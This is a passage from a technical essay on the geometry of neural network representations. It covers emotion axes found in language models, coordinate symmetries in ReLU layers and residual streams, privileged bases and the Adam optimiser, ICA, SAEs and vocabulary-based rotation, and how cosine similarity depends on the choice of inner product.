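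Some of the improvement is probably overfitting, since the regression uses several components and only 27 emotions. Sun and colleagues also tested the axes on 44,728 English words with human ratings, and the correlations fell to 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal figure to missing context, since arousal depends on the situation and an isolated word doesn't describe one. This is plausible, but an overfitted axis would also do badly on new words, so the test can't separate the two explanations. When they steered models along the arousal axis, the emotional intensity of the text did change, so the axis isn't pure noise.

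Sun and colleagues' arousal axis is also poorly determined, because two arousal axes can both fit well and still point in quite different directions. When they replaced the models' own ratings with human ones, the fit for Llama rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Across the three models and all layers, the cosines between the old and new arousal axes were above 0.65, so the axes could be up to 49 degrees apart. For valence the cosines were above 0.90, so those axes were at most 26 degrees apart.

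### Different axes or a different structure?

A self-published replication, *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), applied Anthropic's procedure to Google's Gemma4-31B, using the same 171 emotions and 171,000 stories. PC1 again matched valence, with 32% to 39% of the variance depending on the layer. But the replication concluded that PC2, unlike in Anthropic's study, was not arousal. PC2 ran from emotions such as serene, peaceful and nostalgic to stubborn, vindictive and spiteful, and the replication calls it a "disposition" axis. It mentions differences in architecture and in the prompts that produced the stories as possible explanations for the different result.

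A turn of the axes is another possible explanation. The replication named PC2 from the words at its ends, without a correlation with human arousal ratings. Those words resemble the ones for Claude's PC2, which Sofroniew and colleagues describe as separating serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones, so both axes have calm at one end and some form of anger at the other. The Gemma axis also resembles negative affect in psychology and the danger axis of Dodds and colleagues, who found "serenity" and "tranquil" at the safe end.

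Turning the axes within the plane of valence and arousal probably can't explain everything, however. In Gemma, "terrified" and "hysterical" are at the negative end of PC1, while "vindictive" and "spiteful" are at one end of PC2. Russell's circle puts fear and anger close together because both are unpleasant and agitated, and turning the axes doesn't move them apart. Their separation in Gemma suggests a third contrast, which could be dominance, since an angry person usually seems more in control than a frightened one. PC2 may be a mixture of arousal and dominance, and PC3 may contain the rest of both.

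Such mixing is plausible at layer 40, which the replication plotted, because PC2 and PC3 have similar shares of the variance there (11.7% and 10.2%). By the error formula for neighbouring components, sampling error alone would typically turn these two by about 30 degrees. At layer 15 the shares are 15.7% and 10.2%, and the typical error is about 10 degrees. If PC2 has the same words at its ends in both layers, the near-tie at layer 40 is not the explanation.

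Some of the difference between the models must be structural, because the variances don't depend on the choice of axes. About two-thirds of the way through each model, PC1 accounts for 37% of the variance in Gemma and 26% in Claude. This gap may come from the stories rather than the networks, because Claude wrote its own stories, while a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, wrote the ones used for Gemma.

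A more direct test would be to predict held-out human arousal ratings from the first three to five components of each model, as suggested earlier for valence in the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. If arousal is about as predictable in Gemma as in Claude, the two studies disagree about axes. If it is much less predictable in Gemma, the models differ in structure, or at least in what their leading components contain. Sun and colleagues' results make the first outcome more likely, because arousal in their models was also weak in each component alone and much stronger in several together. Anyone can run the Gemma half of the test, since *Gemotions*, the replication's public repository, includes the emotion vectors for 11 layers.

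A different test, by Belaref and colleagues, uses no axes. They took the average embedding for each of Russell's eight words, fixed "aroused" in first place and tried all 5,040 orders of the other seven. They scored each order by adding up the cosines between neighbours around the circle, which stay the same when the axes are turned, then compared the best order with Russell's. In one text dataset, the best order differed from Russell's only by a swap of "depressed" and "miserable", which many of Russell's students had also swapped. In a collection of podcast recordings, the best order matched Russell's for speech and for speech combined with text, but differed from it in three positions for text alone.

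The podcast results are weaker evidence than a perfect match suggests. The models had already been trained to recognise emotions, and Belaref and colleagues assigned recordings to the eight categories by their human valence and arousal ratings, so any embedding that changes smoothly with those ratings would tend to produce the right order. The emotion vectors from Claude and Gemma don't have this problem, and all eight words (with "content" for "contented") are on the list of 171. Running the same test on them would show whether both models arrange these emotions in a circle. It couldn't show which axis should be called arousal, because a circle looks the same however its axes are turned.

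### A score that splits the coordinates

Some scores depend on the axes even though nobody names an axis or compares it with a rating. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, introduces one called Shesha, which measures whether different halves of a representation's coordinates arrange the inputs in the same way. It works as follows:

1. Split the coordinates at random into two halves.
2. In each half, compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every pair of inputs.
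3. Rank the pairs by distance in each half, and correlate the two rankings.
4. Repeat for many splits and average the correlations.

A score near 1 means either half is enough to recover the arrangement, and a score near 0 means the halves don't agree.

Raju proves with a small example that the score can change when PCA replaces the coordinates, even if no information is lost. The example has four inputs: (2, 1, 2, 1), (2, −1, 2, −1), (−2, 1, −2, 1) and (−2, −1, −2, −1). The third and fourth coordinates are copies of the first and second. There are three ways to split four coordinates into halves:

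| Split | What each half contains | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | one copy of each distinct coordinate | 1 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | one copy of each distinct coordinate | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 4 | two copies of the same coordinate | −½ |

The average is ½. PCA then merges each coordinate with its copy, leaving two components with nonzero variance. The first input becomes (2.83, 1.41), and the others differ from it only in their signs. PCA preserves all distances and angles between the inputs, so CKA between the old and new representations is exactly 1. But two coordinates can be split in only one way, with one component in each half, and the score falls from ½ to −½.

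The score can fall even when the number of coordinates stays the same. Raju's second example keeps all four coordinates and only rotates the first and third within their plane, and the score still falls from ½ to ⅙. The drop was larger in a simulation of 200 inputs with 64 coordinates, all driven by the same five hidden variables plus a little noise. Each half of the coordinates contained information about all five variables, and the score was 0.903. After a rotation to the principal axes, nearly all the information was in five coordinates. Splitting the coordinates randomly then divided those five between the two halves, so the score fell to −0.008, although CKA was still 1.000.

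The same effect can reverse a study's conclusion about how two scores are related. Raju applied various changes to representations from language, vision, audio and biology, then checked whether Shesha rose and fell with CKA. The two scores correlated at 0.75 across changes that didn't involve PCA, but at −0.47 across changes that kept only the leading PC scores. Keeping more components preserves more of the original representation, and CKA moved closer to its maximum as expected, but Shesha fell.

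Raju intends the score to depend on the coordinates, which is reasonable for some purposes. For example, if a researcher plans to train a simple classifier on a subset of neurons, it matters whether another subset would work equally well. Raju tested the score on 170 vision models and six datasets. In five of the datasets, a higher score was associated with less variation between classifiers trained on different subsets, after controlling for how well each model's features suited the task.

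The score is harder to interpret as a property of what a network represents. Raju found that DINOv2, a vision model whose features work well on new tasks, ranks in the bottom quarter for stability on five of the six datasets. This may reflect how the model organises visual information, or only how training happened to align that information with the model's coordinates. Recomputing the score after applying many random rotations to each model would help to separate the two explanations. If DINOv2 still ranked low on average, its coordinates would not explain its low rank.

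## Is any set of axes in a network not arbitrary?

Raju's stability score is only worth interpreting if a network's own coordinates are special. They are special in the parts of a network that process each coordinate separately. In other parts, we could rotate all the coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights, and get exactly the same outputs.

### Which changes can the weights absorb?

If two layers have no activation function between them, the cancelling matrices described earlier can be any invertible matrix *A* and its inverse. The layers compute *W*₂*W*₁*x* for an input *x*, and replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged. The coordinates, distances and angles between the two layers are therefore arbitrary.

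ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes most of this freedom. The layers now compute *W*₂ReLU(*W*₁*x*). If we replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁, we can compensate in the next layer only if some invertible matrix *B* satisfies ReLU(*Az*) = *B* ReLU(*z*) for every *z*. Reordering the coordinates satisfies this condition, and so does multiplying each coordinate by a positive number, since ReLU(3*z*) = 3 ReLU(*z*).

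No other *A* works. Suppose *A* mixes two coordinates, so that the layer computes ReLU(*z*₁ + *z*₂). This function bends along the line *z*₁ + *z*₂ = 0, but a weighted sum of ReLU(*z*₁) and ReLU(*z*₂) can bend only where *z*₁ or *z*₂ is zero, so no such sum can equal it. Reversing a coordinate's sign also fails, because at *z* = −1, ReLU(−*z*) is 1 but every multiple of ReLU(*z*) is 0.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out the allowed changes for several activation functions. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only reordering. *Relative Representations* (2024) adds that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also allows at most reordering and rescaling. A layer with 4,096 ReLU neurons has 4,096 free scale factors, one per neuron, compared with 16.8 million free numbers between two linear layers.

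The residual stream of a transformer lies between these cases. Each block of the network normalises the stream before reading it, often with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any rotation *Q* of the stream leaves the outputs unchanged if we adjust the weights as follows (activations are rows here):

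1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which produces the first activations, by *Q*. Each activation *x* becomes *xQ*.
2. Leave RMSNorm alone. A rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before and its output is simply rotated.
3. Multiply the weights that read from the stream by *Q*ᵀ. Since *xQQ*ᵀ*W* = *xW*, each block computes what it did before.
4. Multiply the weights that write to the stream by *Q*, so that each block adds its result in the rotated coordinates.
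5. Multiply the final output matrix by *Q*ᵀ, which cancels the rotation.

Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Stretching coordinates and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating first, so the argument holds only after we move the gains into the weights that read from the stream. *QuaRot* (2024) does this before rotating a model.

A general invertible map wouldn't work, because it changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, so RMSNorm would divide by the wrong amounts. Doubling every coordinate is harmless, since RMSNorm cancels it. The residual stream can thus be rotated and uniformly scaled, which are the same changes that Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity score to ignore.

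Some transformers use LayerNorm instead, which first subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. The coordinates of the point A = (3, 1) from earlier have a mean of 2, so subtracting it gives (1, −1), which has length 1.41. After the 45-degree turn, A's coordinates are (2.83, −1.41), and subtracting their mean gives (2.12, −2.12), which has length 3. The rotation has changed what LayerNorm removes. The subtraction singles out one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and that direction isn't a coordinate axis.

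Rewriting the network's weights removes even this exception. Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, and the gains into the weights that read from it. This leaves plain RMSNorm, so the rewritten network can be rotated freely. In real models, they rotated the stream to its principal components and deleted the smallest ones. Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks after losing up to 25% of its parameters.

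The number of coordinates isn't fixed either. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that *Q* can be rectangular, which places the stream in a wider space without changing the outputs. Attention has a similar freedom. A transformer computes how much one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of a "query" and a "key" vector, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that rotating both vectors by the same matrix preserves these dot products.

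| Place in the network | Changes that other weights can absorb | What stays meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear layers | Any invertible map | Neither distances nor angles |
| At a ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling of coordinates | The axes themselves |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotation and uniform scaling | Angles and ratios of distances |

### Privileged axes and the features on them

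In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) count the axes of a ReLU layer as a privileged basis, but not those of the residual stream. In their view, it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable if its layer has a privileged basis, because otherwise the neuron is one direction among many.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. In one of the toy models, a small network has to represent five features in two dimensions. When most features are active at once, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network represents all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. No pair of axes can line up with all five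 features.

### Why does the residual stream have special coordinates?

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reached up to 20 times the size of any other. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced values above 6 in magnitude.

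They also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a set of numbers after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It is 3 for a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. For example, if 1,279 coordinates have Gaussian values with standard deviation 1 and the last has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation would spread that large value across all the coordinates, adding or subtracting roughly 0.6 at each, and bring the kurtosis back to about 3. The model's activations likewise had kurtosis far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

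Elhage and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Normalisation.** They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The extreme values remained.
- **Rounding in the finished model.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so some coordinates might be better for storing large values. But rotating the trained model changed its loss (its average prediction error, about 3.02) by only a tiny amount.
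- **Rounding during training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their streams was about 3.

In one rotated model, where every layer shared the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each layer had its own rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished from those coordinates too. They therefore seem to build up because the layers all compute in the same coordinates.

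The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights during training. Ordinary gradient descent steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Adam also divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates and points at 45 degrees to the first axis, while ordinary gradient descent points at 18 degrees. If we had rotated the axes so that the first one lay along the gradient, Adam would have stepped along the gradient too, at 18 degrees to the original first axis. Adam's path thus depends on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

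In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each algorithm. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all directions alike, it stayed near 0. They call this conclusive, and it is strong evidence for a model of this size. However, gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the models also differed in how long they trained. Nobody has shown that Adam explains all the extreme coordinates in large models.

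Training makes the residual stream's axes special, even though the model's outputs don't depend on the choice of axes. QuaRot rotates the activations to remove extreme values without changing the model's outputs, which makes the activations easier to store with only 4 bits per number. A large value on one coordinate doesn't show that the coordinate represents a concept.

### Do neuron axes matter in practice?

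A ReLU should make the axes of a layer matter, because the information it destroys depends on the axes. For example, it maps both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both. A quarter turn before the ReLU moves these points to (1, 1) and (2, 1), which stay distinct. But the same turn moves (1, 1) and (1, 2) to (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), which the ReLU then maps to the same point, (0, 1).

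Godfrey and colleagues tested this on small image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). As expected from the algebra, accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

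*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) made the test harder by rotating successive layers of a network that had 92% accuracy and retraining the remaining layers after each rotation. Retraining the later layers didn't undo the damage, and errors grew with depth. The rotated layers did about as badly as untrained layers with random weights. This means that the features a network learns are fitted to the axes on which its activation function acts. It doesn't imply that some axes were better before training, since rotating Gaussian initial weights gives an equally likely starting point.

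Godfrey and colleagues also found that rotating the axes in ResNet-50, an image network, reduced the share of neurons that an automated test could match to human concepts. Rotation caused no such reduction in a modified version without an activation function at the point they measured. This supports reading concepts from individual neurons after a ReLU, but gives no support for doing so in a residual stream.

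It is less clear whether different networks learn the same axes. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) trained image networks from different random seeds and matched neurons across networks by their responses to the same images. As they gradually rotated one network's activations, the average correlation between matched neurons fell steadily, in both early and late layers. The same happened between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different datasets. If each network's axes were random, rotation should have made no difference.

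Brown and colleagues studied similar networks and emphasised how poor the match was. Even with neurons paired as well as possible, the correlation between two networks stayed well below 1, and making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed it. At all but the smallest width, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. The two findings are compatible because a network's own axes can match better than rotated ones and still match badly. Part of the drop that Khosla and Williams found might have a simpler cause. If the activations come after a ReLU, many neurons in both networks may respond more strongly to the same images, such as high-contrast ones. Rotation would give some coordinates the opposite sign and lower the average correlation, even if no individual neurons corresponded. Comparing randomly paired neurons before and after rotation would show how large this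 effect is.

These experiments used ordinary activation functions, so they couldn't separate the effect of the activation function from any other advantage of the coordinate axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them by moving the activation function. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with activation functions that acted along directions other than the coordinate axes. To see where the activations gathered, he proceeded as follows:

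1. Choose two of the activation function's directions and take the plane through them.
2. Sweep a cone around the plane, and record the share of activations inside it at each angle. In the main example, the cone extends about 26 degrees from its centre.
3. Repeat this for every pair of directions. If activations gather along the special directions, the share rises each time the cone passes one of them.

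The share showed almost no pattern before training, but after training it rose and fell as the sweep passed the activation function's directions. Sweeps through planes of coordinate axes or random directions showed no such pattern, apart from one small peak. Bird trained the networks without Adam or any normalisation, so the activation function was the only part that favoured particular directions. This is good causal evidence that activations follow the activation function, though only in small networks. The evidence about concepts is weaker. Bird found a few directions that seemed to respond to sky and water, vehicles, or eyes, but he considers this too little to conclude that the network represents each concept on its own axis.

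### Can the data choose a rotation?

The architecture doesn't determine a rotation of the residual stream's axes, so a researcher who wants one has to get it from the activations or weights. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are then all equal, so variance can't be used to choose a rotation, and any further information has to come from the shape of the distribution.

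Every set of perpendicular axes fits whitened Gaussian data equally well, no matter how much data there is. The probability density depends only on a point's distance from the origin, and rotating the axes doesn't change that distance.

Other distributions do single out axes. Suppose the data come from two independent features with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂. Along an axis at an angle *t* from the first feature, the excess kurtosis is

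κ(*t*) = κ₁ cos⁴ *t* + κ₂ sin⁴ *t*

The table compares Gaussian features with features that have an excess kurtosis of 16, roughly that of a yes-or-no feature present in 5% of inputs.

| Features | 0° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First sparse, second Gaussian | 16 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Both sparse | 16 | 10 | 8 | 16 |

When both features are sparse, the kurtosis peaks on the features' own axes and is lowest halfway between them, because a mixture of independent features is closer to a Gaussian than the features themselves. When only one is sparse, the kurtosis still peaks on its axis, and the other axis has to be perpendicular to it. When both are Gaussian, the kurtosis is the same at every angle.

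Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this principle. Pierre Comon published its main identifiability theorem in 1994. If the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent features, and at most one feature is Gaussian, then the data determine the features up to order and scale (including sign). The scale is undetermined because doubling a feature and halving its direction gives the same data. In the earlier example, two independent features had directions 60 degrees apart, and PC1 fell halfway between them. ICA can recover both directions unless both features are Gaussian, because whitening makes the directions perpendicular and a rotation can then align the axes with them.

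The theorem's assumptions are hard for a neural network to meet. Superposition breaks the requirement that there are no more features than dimensions, and many concepts aren't independent. Formal complaints tend to be negative, for example. ICA still returns axes in these cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are the features.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tried the method on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. They whitened the embeddings with PCA, then searched for the rotation that made the distribution of values along each axis as far from Gaussian as possible. Many of the resulting axes were easy to name. For example, "Ferrari" had high values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

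Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, rotates a set of axes to maximise the variance of the squared loadings on each axis, where loadings are the weights that an axis gives to the original coordinates. This favours axes with a few large loadings and many near zero. For example, two axes with loadings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) would become (1, 0) and (0, 1). This makes sense for climate data, where each coordinate is a place and a pattern confined to one region is easier to understand. In a residual stream, however, it favours the stream's own coordinates. If a researcher applies varimax to the unscaled loadings of all the principal components, it returns the original coordinate axes. Applying the same criterion to the inputs' scores avoids this problem and works more like ICA.

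Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use sparsity instead. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the simplest version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of those weights. This penalty depends on the axes. For an activation at (1, 0), the absolute values of the coordinates sum to 1, but on axes rotated by 45 degrees they are about 0.71 each and sum to about 1.41. SAEs can also have more directions than the activation has coordinates, so unlike ICA they could represent the five features in the pentagon. But the researcher still chooses the size of the dictionary and how heavily to penalise extra features.

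### Kurtosis over words instead of coordinates

Even in a layer with a privileged basis, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for separating these concepts using only the model's weights. It multiplies a neuron's weight vector *w* by the model's output matrix *U*, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. A neuron that mainly promotes words about one subject has a few large numbers and many small ones, so its kurtosis over the vocabulary is high. The median neuron already known to represent a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in one language model and 95% in another.

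For each neuron, ROTATE searches for a vector *v* with the same length as *w* and high kurtosis over the vocabulary, while penalising vectors that point too far from *w*. It then hides the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and searches again. Fifty rounds produce a list of directions, which Avrahamy and colleagues call vocabulary channels.

Unlike the kurtosis that revealed extreme coordinates in the residual stream, this kurtosis is taken over the vocabulary and doesn't change when the stream is rotated. Rotation changes *w* to *wQ* and *U* to *Q*ᵀ*U*, so their product is still *wU*. The vocabulary therefore provides a reference that doesn't depend on the stream's axes, as long as the normalisation gains have been folded into the weights.

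To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one, then write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated its neuron significantly more than the others did. In two layers each of Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46% to 71% of the channels passed. The best SAE features passed 34% to 49% of the time, and a random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose individual neurons.

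Removing a channel from a neuron's output weights also reduced the frequency of that channel's words by 87% to 90% when the researchers decoded the weights into text. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those words 14% to 24% more frequent on average.

### Is the criterion just another arbitrary choice?

A sceptic could object that these methods only replace an arbitrary choice of axes with an arbitrary choice of criterion. PCA selects axes for variance, ICA for independence, varimax for simple loadings and SAEs for sparsity. The network doesn't determine which criterion is right.

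The objection is correct about the choice of criterion, but one criterion can still do better than another on data that wasn't used to fit the axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, with no information about translations, then paired the axes across languages by their correlations on translated words. The ICA axes matched closely, while PCA axes paired the same way matched much less well. Pairing by best correlation would make even unrelated axes look somewhat similar, but this affected the PCA comparison equally. The ICA axes also matched better than the PCA axes between two kinds of English embedding and between several image models.

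Knowing that a method looks for non-Gaussian directions isn't enough to judge it. Besides ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues tried FastICA, a standard ICA program that also searches for directions far from Gaussian one at a time. It did no better than chance on Gemma-2. The two methods had a similar general preference for non-Gaussian directions, so the details of how each applied it must have mattered.

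However, some tests on new data are too easy to settle the question. If two eigenvalues are far apart, PCA will return nearly the same axes from a second sample of the same inputs, even if each axis blends two features. Blended axes are less likely to reappear in another language, because the blend depends on how strongly each feature varies, which can differ between languages. Predicting which new texts will activate a neuron tests both a direction and the name a researcher has given it, but two different directions could still pass.

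## What does the cosine between two directions depend on?

The cosine between two directions depends on the choice of axes, even though it compares the directions with each other. It stays the same when the axes rotate, but changes when an axis is stretched or the origin moves.

### How stretching changes an angle

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. Here is what happens to them under four changes of coordinates:

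| Change | New vectors | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 45° | (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41) | 0.71 | 45° |
| Stretch the second axis by 3 | (1, 0) and (1, 3) | 0.32 | 72° |
| Stretch the first axis by 3 | (3, 0) and (3, 1) | 0.95 | 18° |
| Move the origin to (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 90° |

A researcher who found a cosine of 0.32 might conclude that a network represents two concepts fairly separately, while one who found 0.95 might conclude that it hardly distinguishes them. But a linear layer that takes these coordinates as input can undo either stretch.

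Moving the origin affects cosines between activations and between averages of activations. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues measured each of Claude's 171 emotion vectors from their mean, so the cosine between any two depends partly on the other 169. Moving the origin doesn't change the difference between two averages, because it shifts both equally.

To write the effect of stretching in general, let *D* be an invertible matrix that changes *u* to *Du* and *v* to *Dv*. The new dot product is (*Du*)ᵀ(*Dv*) = *u*ᵀ*D*ᵀ*Dv*, so with *G* = *D*ᵀ*D* the new cosine is

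cos(*Du*, *Dv*) = *u*ᵀ*Gv* / √(*u*ᵀ*Gu* · *v*ᵀ*Gv*)

If *D* is a rotation, *G* is the identity matrix and the cosine stays the same. Uniform scaling multiplies *G* by a constant, which cancels in the cosine. Stretching the second axis by 3 gives a *G* with 1 and 9 on its diagonal, and the cosine becomes 1/√10, or about 0.32.

The expression *u*ᵀ*Gv* is an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles. Choosing coordinates and then taking the ordinary cosine is therefore the same as choosing an inner product. Taking the cosine in the coordinates the network happens to use is also a choice, with *G* equal to the identity.

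If an invertible linear map's largest stretch is κ times its smallest, it can give two perpendicular vectors a cosine as high as (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1). This is 0.8 for κ = 3 and 0.995 for κ = 20. Only parallel vectors, whose cosine is exactly 1 or −1, keep the same cosine under every such map.

The dot product of a classifier's weights with an activation does not depend on the coordinates, as long as both are converted together. Suppose a classifier reads a concept from an activation *h* by computing *w*ᵀ*h*. When *h* becomes *Dh*, the weights become *w*ᵀ*D*⁻¹, so the result is unchanged. The same holds if we replace *h* with a steering vector, a vector that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. If the dot product of the classifier's weights and the steering vector is zero, adding the vector doesn't change the classifier's result in any coordinates. A zero dot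 product between two classifiers' weights, or between two steering vectors, can become nonzero when the coordinates change.

### How much do cosines change in a trained network?

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect on small image classifiers. He multiplied a hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix *D* and the final classifier's weights by *D*⁻¹. The predictions stayed identical, and the scores behind them changed by only about 0.00001, which is rounding error.

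| Network | Mean change in cosine | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on Digits (handwritten digits) | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The last column compares each input's ten nearest neighbours, by cosine, before and after the change. It gives the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 neighbours, so about 16% changed, not about 28% as Cain says.

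Cain also varied the strength of the stretch on CIFAR-10. At κ = 1 the matrix is a rotation, and the cosines didn't change. At κ = 20 the mean change in cosine was about 0.08, the overlap fell to about 0.63, and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour. This mean is far below the worst case of 0.995 because few pairs lie at the angle where the stretch changes the cosine most.

The cosines must change as a matter of algebra, so the experiments show only how much they change for the matrices Cain chose. He used small networks and applied *D* just before a linear classifier, whose weights can be adjusted to cancel any invertible map. A transformer's residual stream allows only rotation and uniform scaling, which preserve cosines. Even there, a researcher must choose whether to measure activations before or after the normalisation gains, which scale each coordinate by a different amount.

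Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitened cosines are the same whichever *D* we start from, because whitening undoes the stretch from *D*. But whitening is itself a strong stretch. In the Digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches some directions about 49 times as much as others. Whitened cosines also depend on which inputs we used to compute the covariance.

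### An earlier result from recommender systems

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) had already shown that cosines can be arbitrary in a simpler model. A recommender system starts with a table *X* of which items, such as films, each user chose. Matrix factorisation fits two smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, so that *XAB*ᵀ is close to *X*. Each row of *B* is an item's embedding, and engineers often use the cosine between two rows to judge how similar the items are.

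One common way to train the model is to minimise

‖*X* − *XAB*ᵀ‖² + α‖*AB*ᵀ‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries and α sets the strength of a penalty against overfitting. Both terms depend only on the product *AB*ᵀ. For any invertible diagonal matrix *D*, we can therefore replace *A* with *AD* and *B* with *BD*⁻¹ and get an equally good solution. The predictions are the same, but the item embeddings are stretched.

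The result is most striking when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items. The best product then has the form *VSV*ᵀ, where *V* is a rotation and *S* is diagonal, and we can put *S* in either factor. With two items, for example, the rows of *V* could be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the diagonal entries of *S* could be 0.9 and 0.3. The items then have a cosine of 0 if *B* = *V* and 0.8 if *B* = *VS*. With any number of items, choosing *B* = *V* makes every item perpendicular to every other, so each one appears similar only to itself.

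Another common training method penalises ‖*XA*‖² and ‖*B*‖² separately. Stretching one matrix and shrinking the other then changes the total penalty, so training settles on one scale. Only rotations remain free, and they don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines measure similarity well, since the penalty that determines them has nothing to do with meaning.

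They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. With 50-dimensional embeddings, three reasonable rescalings of the same solution gave very different patterns of cosines. They suggest training directly on cosine similarity, or computing cosines from the smoothed table *XAB*ᵀ, which doesn't depend on *D*.

The separate penalties resemble weight decay, which penalises large weights in deep networks, so weight decay can favour some of the coordinate systems that Cain's construction treats as equivalent. The favoured coordinates may also have some meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts tend to be almost orthogonal in LLaMA-2 under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't determine that dot product.

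### Can meaning determine the inner product?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to find a principled way to choose an inner product. They studied the last step of a language model, in which the model compares the final activation *h* it computed from a text with an unembedding vector γ(*y*) for each word *y* in the vocabulary. The probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(*h*ᵀγ(*y*)).

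Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities. If we replace γ(*y*) with *A*γ(*y*) + β and *h* with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*h*, the matrices cancel, and β adds the same amount to every word's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training objective therefore doesn't determine the angles between unembedding vectors or their origin.

Park and colleagues propose that two concepts should have perpendicular directions if they are causally separable, meaning that every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. A word can't change from English to French and from English to Russian at once, so those two concepts aren't separable. A causal inner product gives zero for every separable pair. It also makes the direction for reading a concept the same as the direction for steering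 it.

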